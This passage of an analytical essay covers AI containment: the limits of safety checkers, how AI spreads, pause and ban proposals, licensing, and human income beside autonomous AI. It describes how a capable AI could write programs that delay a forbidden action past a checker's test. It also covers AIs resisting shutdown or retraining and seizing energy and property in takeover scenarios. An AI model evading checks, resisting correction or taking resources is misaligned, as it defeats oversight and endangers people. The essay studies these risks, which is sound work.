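If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is a certificate, because anyone can check by running the program for that many steps. No similar system of certificates covers every program that never opens the safe. If HaltHarm's harmful action is opening the safe, it is compliant exactly when T never stops, so such a system would also identify every program that runs forever, and no method can do that.

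It is harder to check whether a program keeps a secret. The gatekeeper can run the program with each of two possible secrets and compare the reports, but reports that match so far may differ later. If one report is shorter, the program may have leaked the secret, or it may just be slower in that run and produce the rest later. It is also hard to check whether a program answers every request, because one that has answered the first thousand may not answer the next, and a request that is still unanswered may be answered later.

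All three results rest on the fact that a certificate can establish only what a finite record of visible behaviour settles. Pérez-Acle draws practical advice from this for people who write rules. A finite record can prove that a program has fulfilled the rule "publish a signed statement before acting", and nothing the program does later can undo that. A finite record cannot prove that a program has fulfilled a "never" or "always eventually" rule, so people who need such rules must enforce them by other means.

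Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (8 = 3 + 5, for example), illustrates the problem. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers in order, looks for two primes that add up to each, and opens the safe if it ever fails to find them. The program is short and easy to read. It is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, which mathematicians still do not know. Computers have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, so no feasible trial run would give any sign of danger. When Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, it passed every test. The tests did catch, at step 1,001, a similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million. But to certify the Goldbach program, the gatekeeper would need a proof of the conjecture.

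Such proofs are sometimes found. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, used to supply a similar program, because mathematicians can restate it as a claim that a computer could refute by finding one counterexample. Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), credits the AI model Claude alongside Alpöge and reports that the community around the proof-checking language Lean has verified the result. A gatekeeper could now certify a program that nobody could certify in October. AI that is good at proofs also makes checkers stronger, though what they can never do stays the same.

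A valid certificate can still mislead its reader. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. It used subtraction that gives zero whenever the true result would be negative, so the primes 3 and 3 passed as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written was true, although it was not Goldbach's conjecture. A gatekeeper's certificate can mislead in the same way if it rests on a faulty statement of what the program must not do.

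Adding more rules will not let a rulebook certify every safe program either. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, someone can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. Certifying this program would make it unsafe, so the rulebook never certifies it. The search therefore never succeeds, the safe stays shut, and the program is safe but uncertified. This program is only about as long as the rulebook's own checking program.

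### Time limits and safe lists

Real systems usually limit how long a program may run. With a limit of T steps, all the rules become decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and check whether it breaks them. Pérez-Acle proves that no quicker method is always right. If a checker reached its verdict well before the limit, someone could write a version of Contrary that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, opening the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and stopping without opening it if the verdict is "forbidden". To be right about this program, the checker has to use essentially all T steps.

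For the same reason, the finite memory of real computers is little help. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m internal states, so a program running without new input must eventually stop or start repeating itself. But even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has billions of bits.

In the worst case, a laboratory that wants certainty saves no time by checking a program before running it, because it could instead run the program in a sandbox for the full time and block the forbidden action if the program attempts it. Any check that is faster than this on every program must sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

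Giving no answer is quite acceptable if the gatekeeper then refuses to run the program. Let P be all the permitted programs and O those that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs only a checkable list A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

so that everything in O is on the list and everything on the list is in P. It doesn't have to classify the rest. If O contains only programs that load a number and return it, for example, a glance at the code is enough. If O contains every safe program, no such list exists.

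Engineers already use this approach. The Linux operating system has a verifier that admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe. With "proof-carrying code", each program arrives with a proof for the receiving computer to check. These methods reject some, possibly many, harmless programs. Pérez-Acle measured this loss in systems small enough to classify completely. The crudest safe list, which admitted only systems with no forbidden action anywhere, admitted 71.9% of the permitted systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A more refined list would admit more of them.

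### How often the problem arises

Theorems about all programs do not establish how common the hard cases are. To find out, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. A program counted as safe or unsafe only if there was a sound reason, such as that it had stopped or returned to an earlier state. The error counts excluded programs that could not be classified this way.

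About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. The simplest test was to run a program for a fixed number of steps and permit it if it had not yet opened the safe. With 8 steps, this test missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but 30.2% of those of length 24, the greatest length. At length 24, it missed 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. Across all lengths, it missed two programs with 64 steps and none with 128 or more. For any fixed number of steps, somebody can write a program that waits until after the test to open the safe, but random programs hardly ever do this.

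The test for the rule about secrets wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length, however long it ran. Every program wrongly rejected in the longest tests published the same endless report under both secrets, but at different speeds. One copy was therefore ahead of the other whenever the test stopped, and the difference looked like a leak.

Programs written against a particular checker gave very different results. For each of eight checkers, Pérez-Acle generated a program that consults the checker and does the opposite of what it predicts, using eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole run was right every time, while the other seven were always wrong. Those seven included one that simulated half the run, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, and one that flipped a coin.

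The obstruction is therefore adversarial and not typical, as Pérez-Acle puts it. This is reassuring about honest mistakes, although an AI's programs are not random strings of instructions and might go wrong at different rates. It is much less reassuring about a capable AI that wants to get past the checker, because such an AI could deliberately write programs that are hard to check. Safety then depends on what the checker does when it cannot tell whether a program is safe. If it permits whatever survives a short test, an adversary can delay the forbidden action until the test is over. If it refuses whatever it cannot certify, undecidability makes the AI less useful to the laboratory but not less safe, because an adversary can waste the checker's time and make it reject harmless programs but cannot get a harmful one through.

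### The scope of the theorems

The theorems rule out a checker that works on every program, always gives an answer and is always right. Checkers that drop any one of these requirements are possible, and engineers use them every day.

The impossibility results also give no probability of harm. Turing's theorem applies equally to payroll software and superintelligence, so it cannot explain why one would be more dangerous than the other. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee, and are confident for practical purposes that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may well be right, but the reasons have to come from such a system's capabilities and goals, which computability theory does not address.

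The theorems also don't show that restricting what an AI can touch is futile. The HaltHarm proof depends on such a restriction, because its third step assumes that a Turing machine with no connection to the outside world cannot hurt anyone, whatever it calculates. All the harm comes from the action that follows the calculation. If the keepers could remove every harmful action, Harm could correctly return "false" for every program without reading it. No theorem about programs settles whether a physical box and a human reader can remove them all, because that depends on hardware, covert channels and persuasion.

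## Keeping the technology from spreading

Even if one laboratory contained its best AI perfectly, another could train a similar system, connect it to the internet and sell access to it. To prevent this, people would have to withhold everything a competitor needs: chips, trained models, methods, skilled people and research findings. Some of these are much easier to withhold than others.

### What spreads, and how easily

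Chips are probably the easiest part to control, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones and a large data centre is hard to hide. Suleyman told Axios in 2023 that people could keep control of AI because it runs on chips and fibre-optic cables. He suggested that the thinking behind export controls on China could also apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI. Amodei wants the United States to maintain the export controls while it seeks China's cooperation on safety. But smugglers get some chips through, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If the compute required for a given ability halved every year, a project that needs 32,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in five years.

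A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Some developers keep their weights on guarded servers and sell access over the internet, while others publish them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) calls a model "open-weight" if anyone can download and run it, and "open source" only if the training data and code are also released. Lambert's timeline of open-weight models begins with LLaMA, which Meta offered only to approved researchers in February 2023. Someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. Weights stay secret only if everyone who has them wants to keep them secret and can prevent theft.

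Methods spread through published papers and through employees who change jobs. Suleyman himself went from DeepMind to Google, then to a second start-up and then to Microsoft. Courts in California, where many of the leading companies are based, generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A company can stop publishing papers, but competitors can still see from its products what is possible.

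A research finding may be the hardest thing to contain, because other people can discover the same thing independently. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found such weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

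This secrecy only has to be temporary, because newer cryptographic standards do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, and those systems will be protected if attackers need longer than that to work out the secret. No comparable upgrade would make it harmless for everyone to have a superintelligence.

The government may have wanted more than secrecy. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a newspaper account that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The agency has disputed such reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research,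 arguing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on that. A pause would help only if it delayed attackers more than defenders. It might do the reverse here, because defenders learned from this research that they had to hurry.

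### A lead of a few months

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives an estimate of how long an ability takes to spread beyond the leading companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models, going back to one of Meta's in 2024, were also roughly two to six months behind at launch.

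Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure using a different measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete. Open models trail by about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment closed models can handle tasks about

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open models can. For many purposes that is not a large difference.

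These figures cover only released models, and the companies may have had better ones in private for some time, so the real lead may be longer. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On either estimate, a laboratory that keeps its best system contained has perhaps a year, and possibly only a few months, before others can run an equally capable one without containment. The lag would grow if companies stopped publishing weights, but Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

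### Needed, and close to impossible

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, Suleyman argues that useful technologies have nearly always spread, because each new user gains from them and they keep getting cheaper. AI should be harder to contain than most, since it has so many uses and improves so fast. Containment therefore looks close to impossible, but Suleyman concludes that it must be possible, because the consequences of failure would be so bad.

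This argument is weak, because needing something does not show that people can have it. The conclusion makes more sense as a decision to try, and Suleyman gives reasons to think trying is worthwhile. One is that strict licensing has made air travel extremely safe. But an airline benefits from flying safely even if a careless competitor's planes crash, whereas one developer's failure to contain a superintelligence could harm everyone. By 2025, Suleyman had not met anyone with a reassuring answer to this problem.

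His requirement that everyone keep containment up, all the time, is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose that twenty developers can each build a dangerous system, and that each has a 1% chance per year of letting one escape. If their failures are independent, the chance that nobody fails in ten years is

0.99^(20 × 10) ≈ 0.13,

so there is an 87% chance of at least one escape. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a standard that would be respectable for a single company might not be nearly good enough for an industry.

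Nick Bostrom generalised the worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his best-known example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs turned out to be much harder to make, but nobody knew this before doing the research.

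Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would use a destructive technology. Bostrom doubts that governments could halt technological progress or remove every dangerous motive, which leaves much stronger policing and global governance. At the extreme, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software and human officers monitor the feeds for signs of forbidden work.

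Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he warns that such a system could itself become a tyranny. Whether AI would require anything like it depends largely on hardware. As long as building a dangerous AI takes tens of thousands of chips, inspectors need to watch only data centres and chip factories, which is hardly more intrusive than inspecting nuclear plants. If a few dozen chips were enough, they would have to watch ordinary offices, and if one were enough, people's homes. Better methods reduce the number of chips needed, so a regime that began with modest inspections would have to become more intrusive or less effective, unless it also restricted research into such methods.

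### Slowing down

Developers could at least slow down, as Anthropic did in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI in the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

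The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. The estimate does not cover the delay's other purpose, which was to allow work on security. The six weeks would have been well worth it if that work prevented a theft of the weights.

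The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply again to each new AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI).

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
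|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The two analyses roughly agree, but they share a model, so neither independently confirms the other. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In calculating the figures for the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

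Critics think all this is far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the comparison to slowing from 90 km/h to 85, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

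Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so American companies could not slow down alone for long enough without losing the lead, and the two countries would probably need an agreement. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace progress together.

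### Prohibiting superintelligence

Some people want governments to go further and forbid superintelligence altogether. Bensinger and colleagues expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause extinction, whether a careful or a careless company builds it first, but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. Andrea Miotti (2026), who founded the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now, before another warning shot, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that Britain should ban development at home and then build a coalition for a global ban.

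Both the commentary and Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argue that such a ban would serve every country's interest, because no country gains from an AI that could wipe out humanity. This is an advantage over ordinary arms control, where a state that cheats gets a useful weapon. But the advantage holds only if governments believe they could not control a superintelligence they built. A government that thought it could would expect to gain from building one, and would have a strong reason to cheat. So a treaty would depend on agreement about the danger as much as on inspections.

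*The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) offers the recovery of the ozone layer as a precedent. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and the agreement worked. However, manufacturers could replace those chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans at moderate cost. Superintelligence has no such substitute if its promised benefits require it.

UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* points out that AI already helps to diagnose disease and speed up science without being superintelligent. This shows that a ban on superintelligence would leave some benefits intact, but not that the benefits it gave up would be small. Suleyman proposes building systems that far outperform people in one field, such as medicine, and restricting their autonomy. If that worked, a ban on general superintelligence would sacrifice far fewer benefits.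 But an AI that excelled at medical research might still need much of the general ability that the ban was meant to prevent.

Enforcement is difficult too. Nobody can measure a system's abilities before it is trained, so inspectors would probably have to limit compute instead, and lower the limit as methods improved. They would also need some answer to a country that refused to join. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that no pause followed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month one. Yudkowsky refused to sign that letter because he thought it asked for too little, and he argued in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Many people find this appalling, but a ban that nobody would enforce against a determined violator would mostly restrain the countries and companies already inclined to be careful.

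The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter signed by many prominent figures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action*. The policy analyst Dean Ball objects, asking how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he argues that the ban would require an officially approved institution to build it, and that a group of governments that already have armies and police would then control the most powerful technology ever made.

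Ball's objection is a good one against a temporary ban but weaker against a permanent one, which would not need such an institution. Researchers might also learn a good deal about safety from less capable systems. But even a permanent ban would give inspectors authority over the world's chips, and whoever controlled the inspectors would be well placed to break the ban in secret.

### What a licence is worth

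Restricting AI to a few licensed holders is the moderate alternative to a ban, and it does make the world safer in one respect. In the earlier example, twenty developers with a 1% annual chance of failure had an 87% chance of at least one escape in ten years. With three developers the chance falls to

1 − 0.99^(3 × 10) ≈ 0.26,

or 26%. Governments can also inspect three companies much more thoroughly than twenty.

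The same restriction gives the holders a monopoly, or something close to one. Ordinarily, high profits attract competitors, who bring prices down. Open-weight models now provide that competition for AI companies. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on a common index, at 60% of the price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear among investors that such models will turn AI into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' profit margins. A law that kept powerful models off the open market would remove that threat, whatever its purpose.

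To see how much could be at stake, suppose that AI can do a hundred tasks, that each costs 5 to run, and that their value to customers falls evenly from 100 to almost nothing. If many companies compete, the price falls to about 5 and customers keep nearly all the gain. A single licence holder that charges everyone the same price makes the most profit at about 52.5, halfway between 5 and 100. It then takes half of the possible gain and leaves customers a quarter. The last quarter is lost because nobody pays 52.5 for a task worth 30, even though running it would cost only 5. A holder that could charge each customer the most they would pay might take nearly all the gain.

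Two or three holders might compete hard enough to avoid this, but they could also learn to keep prices high without discussing it. Suleyman's example of air travel is not encouraging, because Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets. The main reason is probably the huge cost of designing an aircraft, but strict certification adds to that cost. Training a frontier model is also very expensive, so AI might end up with few suppliers even without licences.

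Free copying would not spread the gains to everyone. A person who downloads a powerful model still needs chips and electricity to run it, and much of the income could go to the owners of data centres instead of the owners of models. But free copying would let anyone who could rent the hardware enter the business, which a licence would forbid.

The AI Futures Project seeks safety without concentrating AI in a few companies and countries. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes its plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, which should help solve several problems, including this concentration. Governments could also attach conditions to licences, such as price limits or a public share of the profits. But they would have to enforce those conditions against the few companies whose AI their economies, and perhaps their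 armies, had come to depend on.

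## If AI cannot be contained: survival, property and income beside autonomous AI

Suppose that bans, licences and confinement all fail, and nobody can restrain AI that does every job better than people. People could lose control this way without any conflict. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that competing firms will hand their decisions to AI because human decisions are slower. They expect the change to be irreversible, since AI's abilities would keep growing faster than people's. They also expect control to concentrate in one system, because developers or the AI itself can copy a superior program onto all the available hardware.

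Whether people then have an income depends on whether they survive, whether the AIs respect their property, and whether they have anything the AIs want to buy.

### The argument for extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody would survive. The shorter statement of the argument by Bensinger and colleagues rests on five premises, and each faces a serious objection.

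1. AI will not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge an AI by adding chips. The objection concerns the pace. Bensinger and colleagues claim that AI vastly outstrips people at a task very soon after it can do the task at all, but chess programs played for decades before one beat the world champion. A commenter on Bensinger and colleagues thought that three years with AIs of roughly human ability would make a takeover about a third as likely. A defender of the essay conceded that the passage was hyperbolic.

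2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently. Long tasks require an agent that keeps finding ways around obstacles, and being switched off is an obstacle to almost any goal. But persistence within a task is not the same as having a lasting aim. The chess program Stockfish, which Bensinger and colleagues use as their example, fights for every game and makes no attempt to stop anyone from closing it.

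3. The goals will be the wrong ones. Training shapes an AI's behaviour without letting developers choose its goals directly, much as evolution favoured people who had children and left them with a taste for sugar. The economists' survey *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes the milder point that nobody can be sure what such agents are optimising. Critics reply that lessons from weaker systems may carry over, as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A defender answered with an invented count. Suppose that two dozen things change once an AI is able to take over, and that developers see early signs of twelve and foresee another six. Six surprises remain, and one might be enough.

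4. An AI with the wrong goals will want what people live on. Land, energy and matter are useful for almost any purpose, and people might also build a rival AI. However, people need very little of what a superintelligence could reach, so even slight concern for them might be enough to save them.

5. It will be able to take these things. Bensinger and colleagues picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, and so do nearly two centuries of thinking a week. But experiments and factories take time however fast anyone thinks. Bensinger and colleagues grant this, and reply that a fast thinker would plan more carefully and work with very small machines or microbes, which allow quicker tests.

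The argument makes extinction a serious possibility but not a near certainty, because the third and fourth premises do not establish that the AI's goals would leave no room for people at all. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which sets out a similar argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes between the claim that AIs will take power from people and the claim that this will be an existential catastrophe. Someone can accept the first claim and still ask how people would live afterwards.

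People might survive only for a while. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI that promotes human consumption but works from a list that omits something vital, such as fresh water. People are safe until the AI finds a way to produce everything on the list without it. Rapid growth might also have side effects that create a small risk of extinction every year. If that risk stays constant at m per year, humanity would last 1/m years on average, or 200 years at a risk of 0.5%. Or the AI might stop working, leaving people with factories they couldn't run or repair.

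### Two economies on one planet

The most detailed account of survival without control is the "dual human–TAI economy" of Growiec and colleagues. It begins when autonomous AIs, rather than the companies that built them, decide how to use the income from their work. Managers might grant them this authority to gain market share, or the AIs might take it. They could hold property as legal persons, work through human "puppets", or operate illegally. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out that automated payments and smart contracts (agreements that software carries out) already allow a system to run indefinitely without human oversight.

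The AIs spend their earnings on machines. As long as they respect human property, people accumulate capital too. Growiec and colleagues expect ζ, here the AIs' share of all capital, to approach 1 because the AI economy grows faster. In the following illustration, AIs start with 1% of all capital, and their capital grows by 20% a year while people's grows by 2%. Both rates are invented, but they are close to figures in Growiec and Prettner, who think a fully automated economy might grow by 20–30% a year and assume 1.75% for one still limited by human decisions.

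| Year | Human-owned capital | AI-owned capital | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 121 | 6 | 5% |
| 20 | 147 | 38 | 21% |
| 30 | 179 | 237 | 57% |
| 40 | 219 | 1,470 | 87% |
| 50 | 266 | 9,100 | 97% |

The AIs own more than people after about 28 years. Starting them with a tenth as much capital would delay this by only about 14 years, so a government that kept AIs' early holdings small would gain little unless it also slowed their growth.

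People's capital has nearly tripled in this example, so they are not poor, although they now own only 3% of the total. Growiec and colleagues expect inequality among people to decline after an initial rise, because the human economy still depends on human work. This counts against the either-branch argument, since most people would keep their jobs. But this outcome requires the AIs to trade mainly with one another. If they sold their services to people at cost, human employers would have much less reason to hire anyone.

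A shrinking share hurts people when they and the AIs need the same scarce things. Suppose the supply of energy is fixed, income is proportional to capital, and people and AIs each spend a tenth of their income on energy. People's share of the energy then falls from 99% to 3% over fifty years, even though nobody has stolen anything from them. Anyone who owned a power station would gain a lot from the higher prices, but everyone else would be bidding against the AIs for heat and food. Energy supplies would surely grow in practice, but they would have to grow about as fast as the AIs' demand to prevent this.

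Competition of this kind could also end the arrangement. In what Growiec and colleagues call the "TAI economy", the AIs stop respecting human property and take over all physical capital, perhaps after a conflict over energy, land or minerals. ζ then jumps to 1, and people receive only the income the AIs choose to give them, possibly none. The paper leaves this case out of its analysis of taxes and transfers because human policy would have no effect.

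The illustration does not show whether the AIs would seize what people own. By year 50, people own so little that the AIs would gain little by taking it, but people would also be less able to resist. An AI economy that moved into space might avoid the conflict, though its first factories would presumably be on Earth.

### Foreign owners and AI owners

Growiec and colleagues can treat ownership by foreigners and ownership by AIs alike because measures of inequality among residents count only what residents receive. Suppose a country's machines earn 100 a year and outsiders own 60% of them. Of the remaining 40, one family receives 30 and everybody else shares 10. The family gets three times as much as all other residents combined, whether the outsiders' 60 goes to foreign shareholders or to an AI's own account.

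This supports the either-branch argument, especially for the many countries without a leading AI company. Much of the gain from AI there would go to foreign owners if AI can be used safely, and to the AIs themselves if it cannot be contained. A worker with no capital would face much the same competition from machines either way.

Autonomous AI resembles foreign owners only in how income is divided. Foreign owners need air and food, so they have no reason to make the planet uninhabitable. They also spend part of their profits on things that people make and sell. A government can tax their sales, bargain with their governments or, at worst, seize their data centres, whereas an AI that nobody can restrain pays tax only if it chooses to. Foreign owners' profits are also human income, which an international agreement could in principle share out.

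*How to Count AIs* (2026) accepts that companies run by AIs may come to control a large part of the economy, and proposes taxing them and redistributing the money. It notes that people would still have the vote. Taxes might also discourage AIs less than they discourage people, since heavily taxed workers choose leisure over work and an AI may have no use for leisure. Taxation is a good answer to a dual economy in which AIs obey the law, but it does not help once they can refuse to pay.

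### Trade and a living wage

AIs might keep people alive because people are useful to them. The usual argument is comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal income. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant, although she is better at both jobs.

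Likewise, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers, even if its robots would do the work better, because running the robots would use chips it could devote to mathematics. Salib and Goldstein think people could become immensely wealthy this way.

Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from a trade. It does not guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. The most an AI would pay for a day's work is what the work would cost the AI to do itself. If a robot needs e units of energy and c hours of chip time, and each chip-hour is worth v units of energy, then

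highest wage = e + c × v.

Suppose, for illustration, that e is 1 kilowatt-hour and c is 2 hours. If chips are so plentiful that v is almost zero, the AI will pay at most about 1 kilowatt-hour. A person eats about 2.3 kilowatt-hours of food a day, and growing the food takes more. Both sides would gain from a wage of 0.9 kilowatt-hours, but a worker with nothing else to live on would still starve. If chips are scarce and v is 10, the highest wage is 21 kilowatt-hours, which might support a person quite well.

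Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that very capable AIs would end the energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, and would then be short of chips instead. But AIs with abundant energy would also have a strong reason to build more chips, which would lower v. Human wages would stay high only if chips remained scarce for a very long time.

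Trade also presumes property rights, because a landowner can hold out for a good price only if the buyer won't simply take the land. As Bensinger and colleagues put it, people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned the surplus horses into glue. Horses never owned anything or signed a contract, so the comparison fits people poorly now, but it would fit better if AIs stopped recognising what people own.

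### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein propose to make peaceful trade more likely by giving sufficiently capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. At present an AI is the property of a company, which has good reason to retrain or shut down any AI whose goals differ from its own. Such an AI has good reason to resist, and threatening it with punishment adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. Their model gives the two sides these invented payoffs:

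| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | people 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | people 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to attack would not help, since no court would be left to enforce it. A promise never to switch AIs off would not be credible either, because people would gain by breaking it later.

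Courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that trades chip time for a cancer treatment. In the model, each round of honest trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and they can trade again as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 rounds, each side has received 5,001, more than it would have gained from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to privacy, reproduction or self-improvement, because these could let AIs gain strength quickly or in secret.

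There is evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. That is encouraging, but neither group in such studies could do everything better than the other, as autonomous AI might.

The sum of 5,001 gives a trade in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more rounds were needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each round is worth a fraction d of the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. An AI could discount the future by nearly 20% a year and still prefer trade if rounds were daily, but a discount of 0.06% a year would be too much if they were yearly. Any chance that the other side will attack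 first has the same effect as a discount.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even with patient players, because a side that expects the other to attack should attack too. They think legal rights would also help with this problem by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

The proposal also applies only to AIs that are strong enough to threaten people but not so strong that they have nothing to fear from a war, as Salib said in podcast episode *44* (Filan, 2025). Those AIs could use their property to become strong enough not to fear one. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights war would come at once, so granting them would at worst delay it, and that the law could withdraw the rights from any AI that built up its power to harm people. This reply is convincing if the alternative is war, but if people could have contained those AIs or trained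 them to be safe, giving them property would be a needless risk.

Peace could also come on poor terms for people. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 40% from fighting, and both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 95%, they can expect 76% from fighting and people only 4%, so a peace acceptable to both could leave people with between 4% and 24%. A small share of a vastly larger economy might still be plenty, if people divided it reasonably among themselves.

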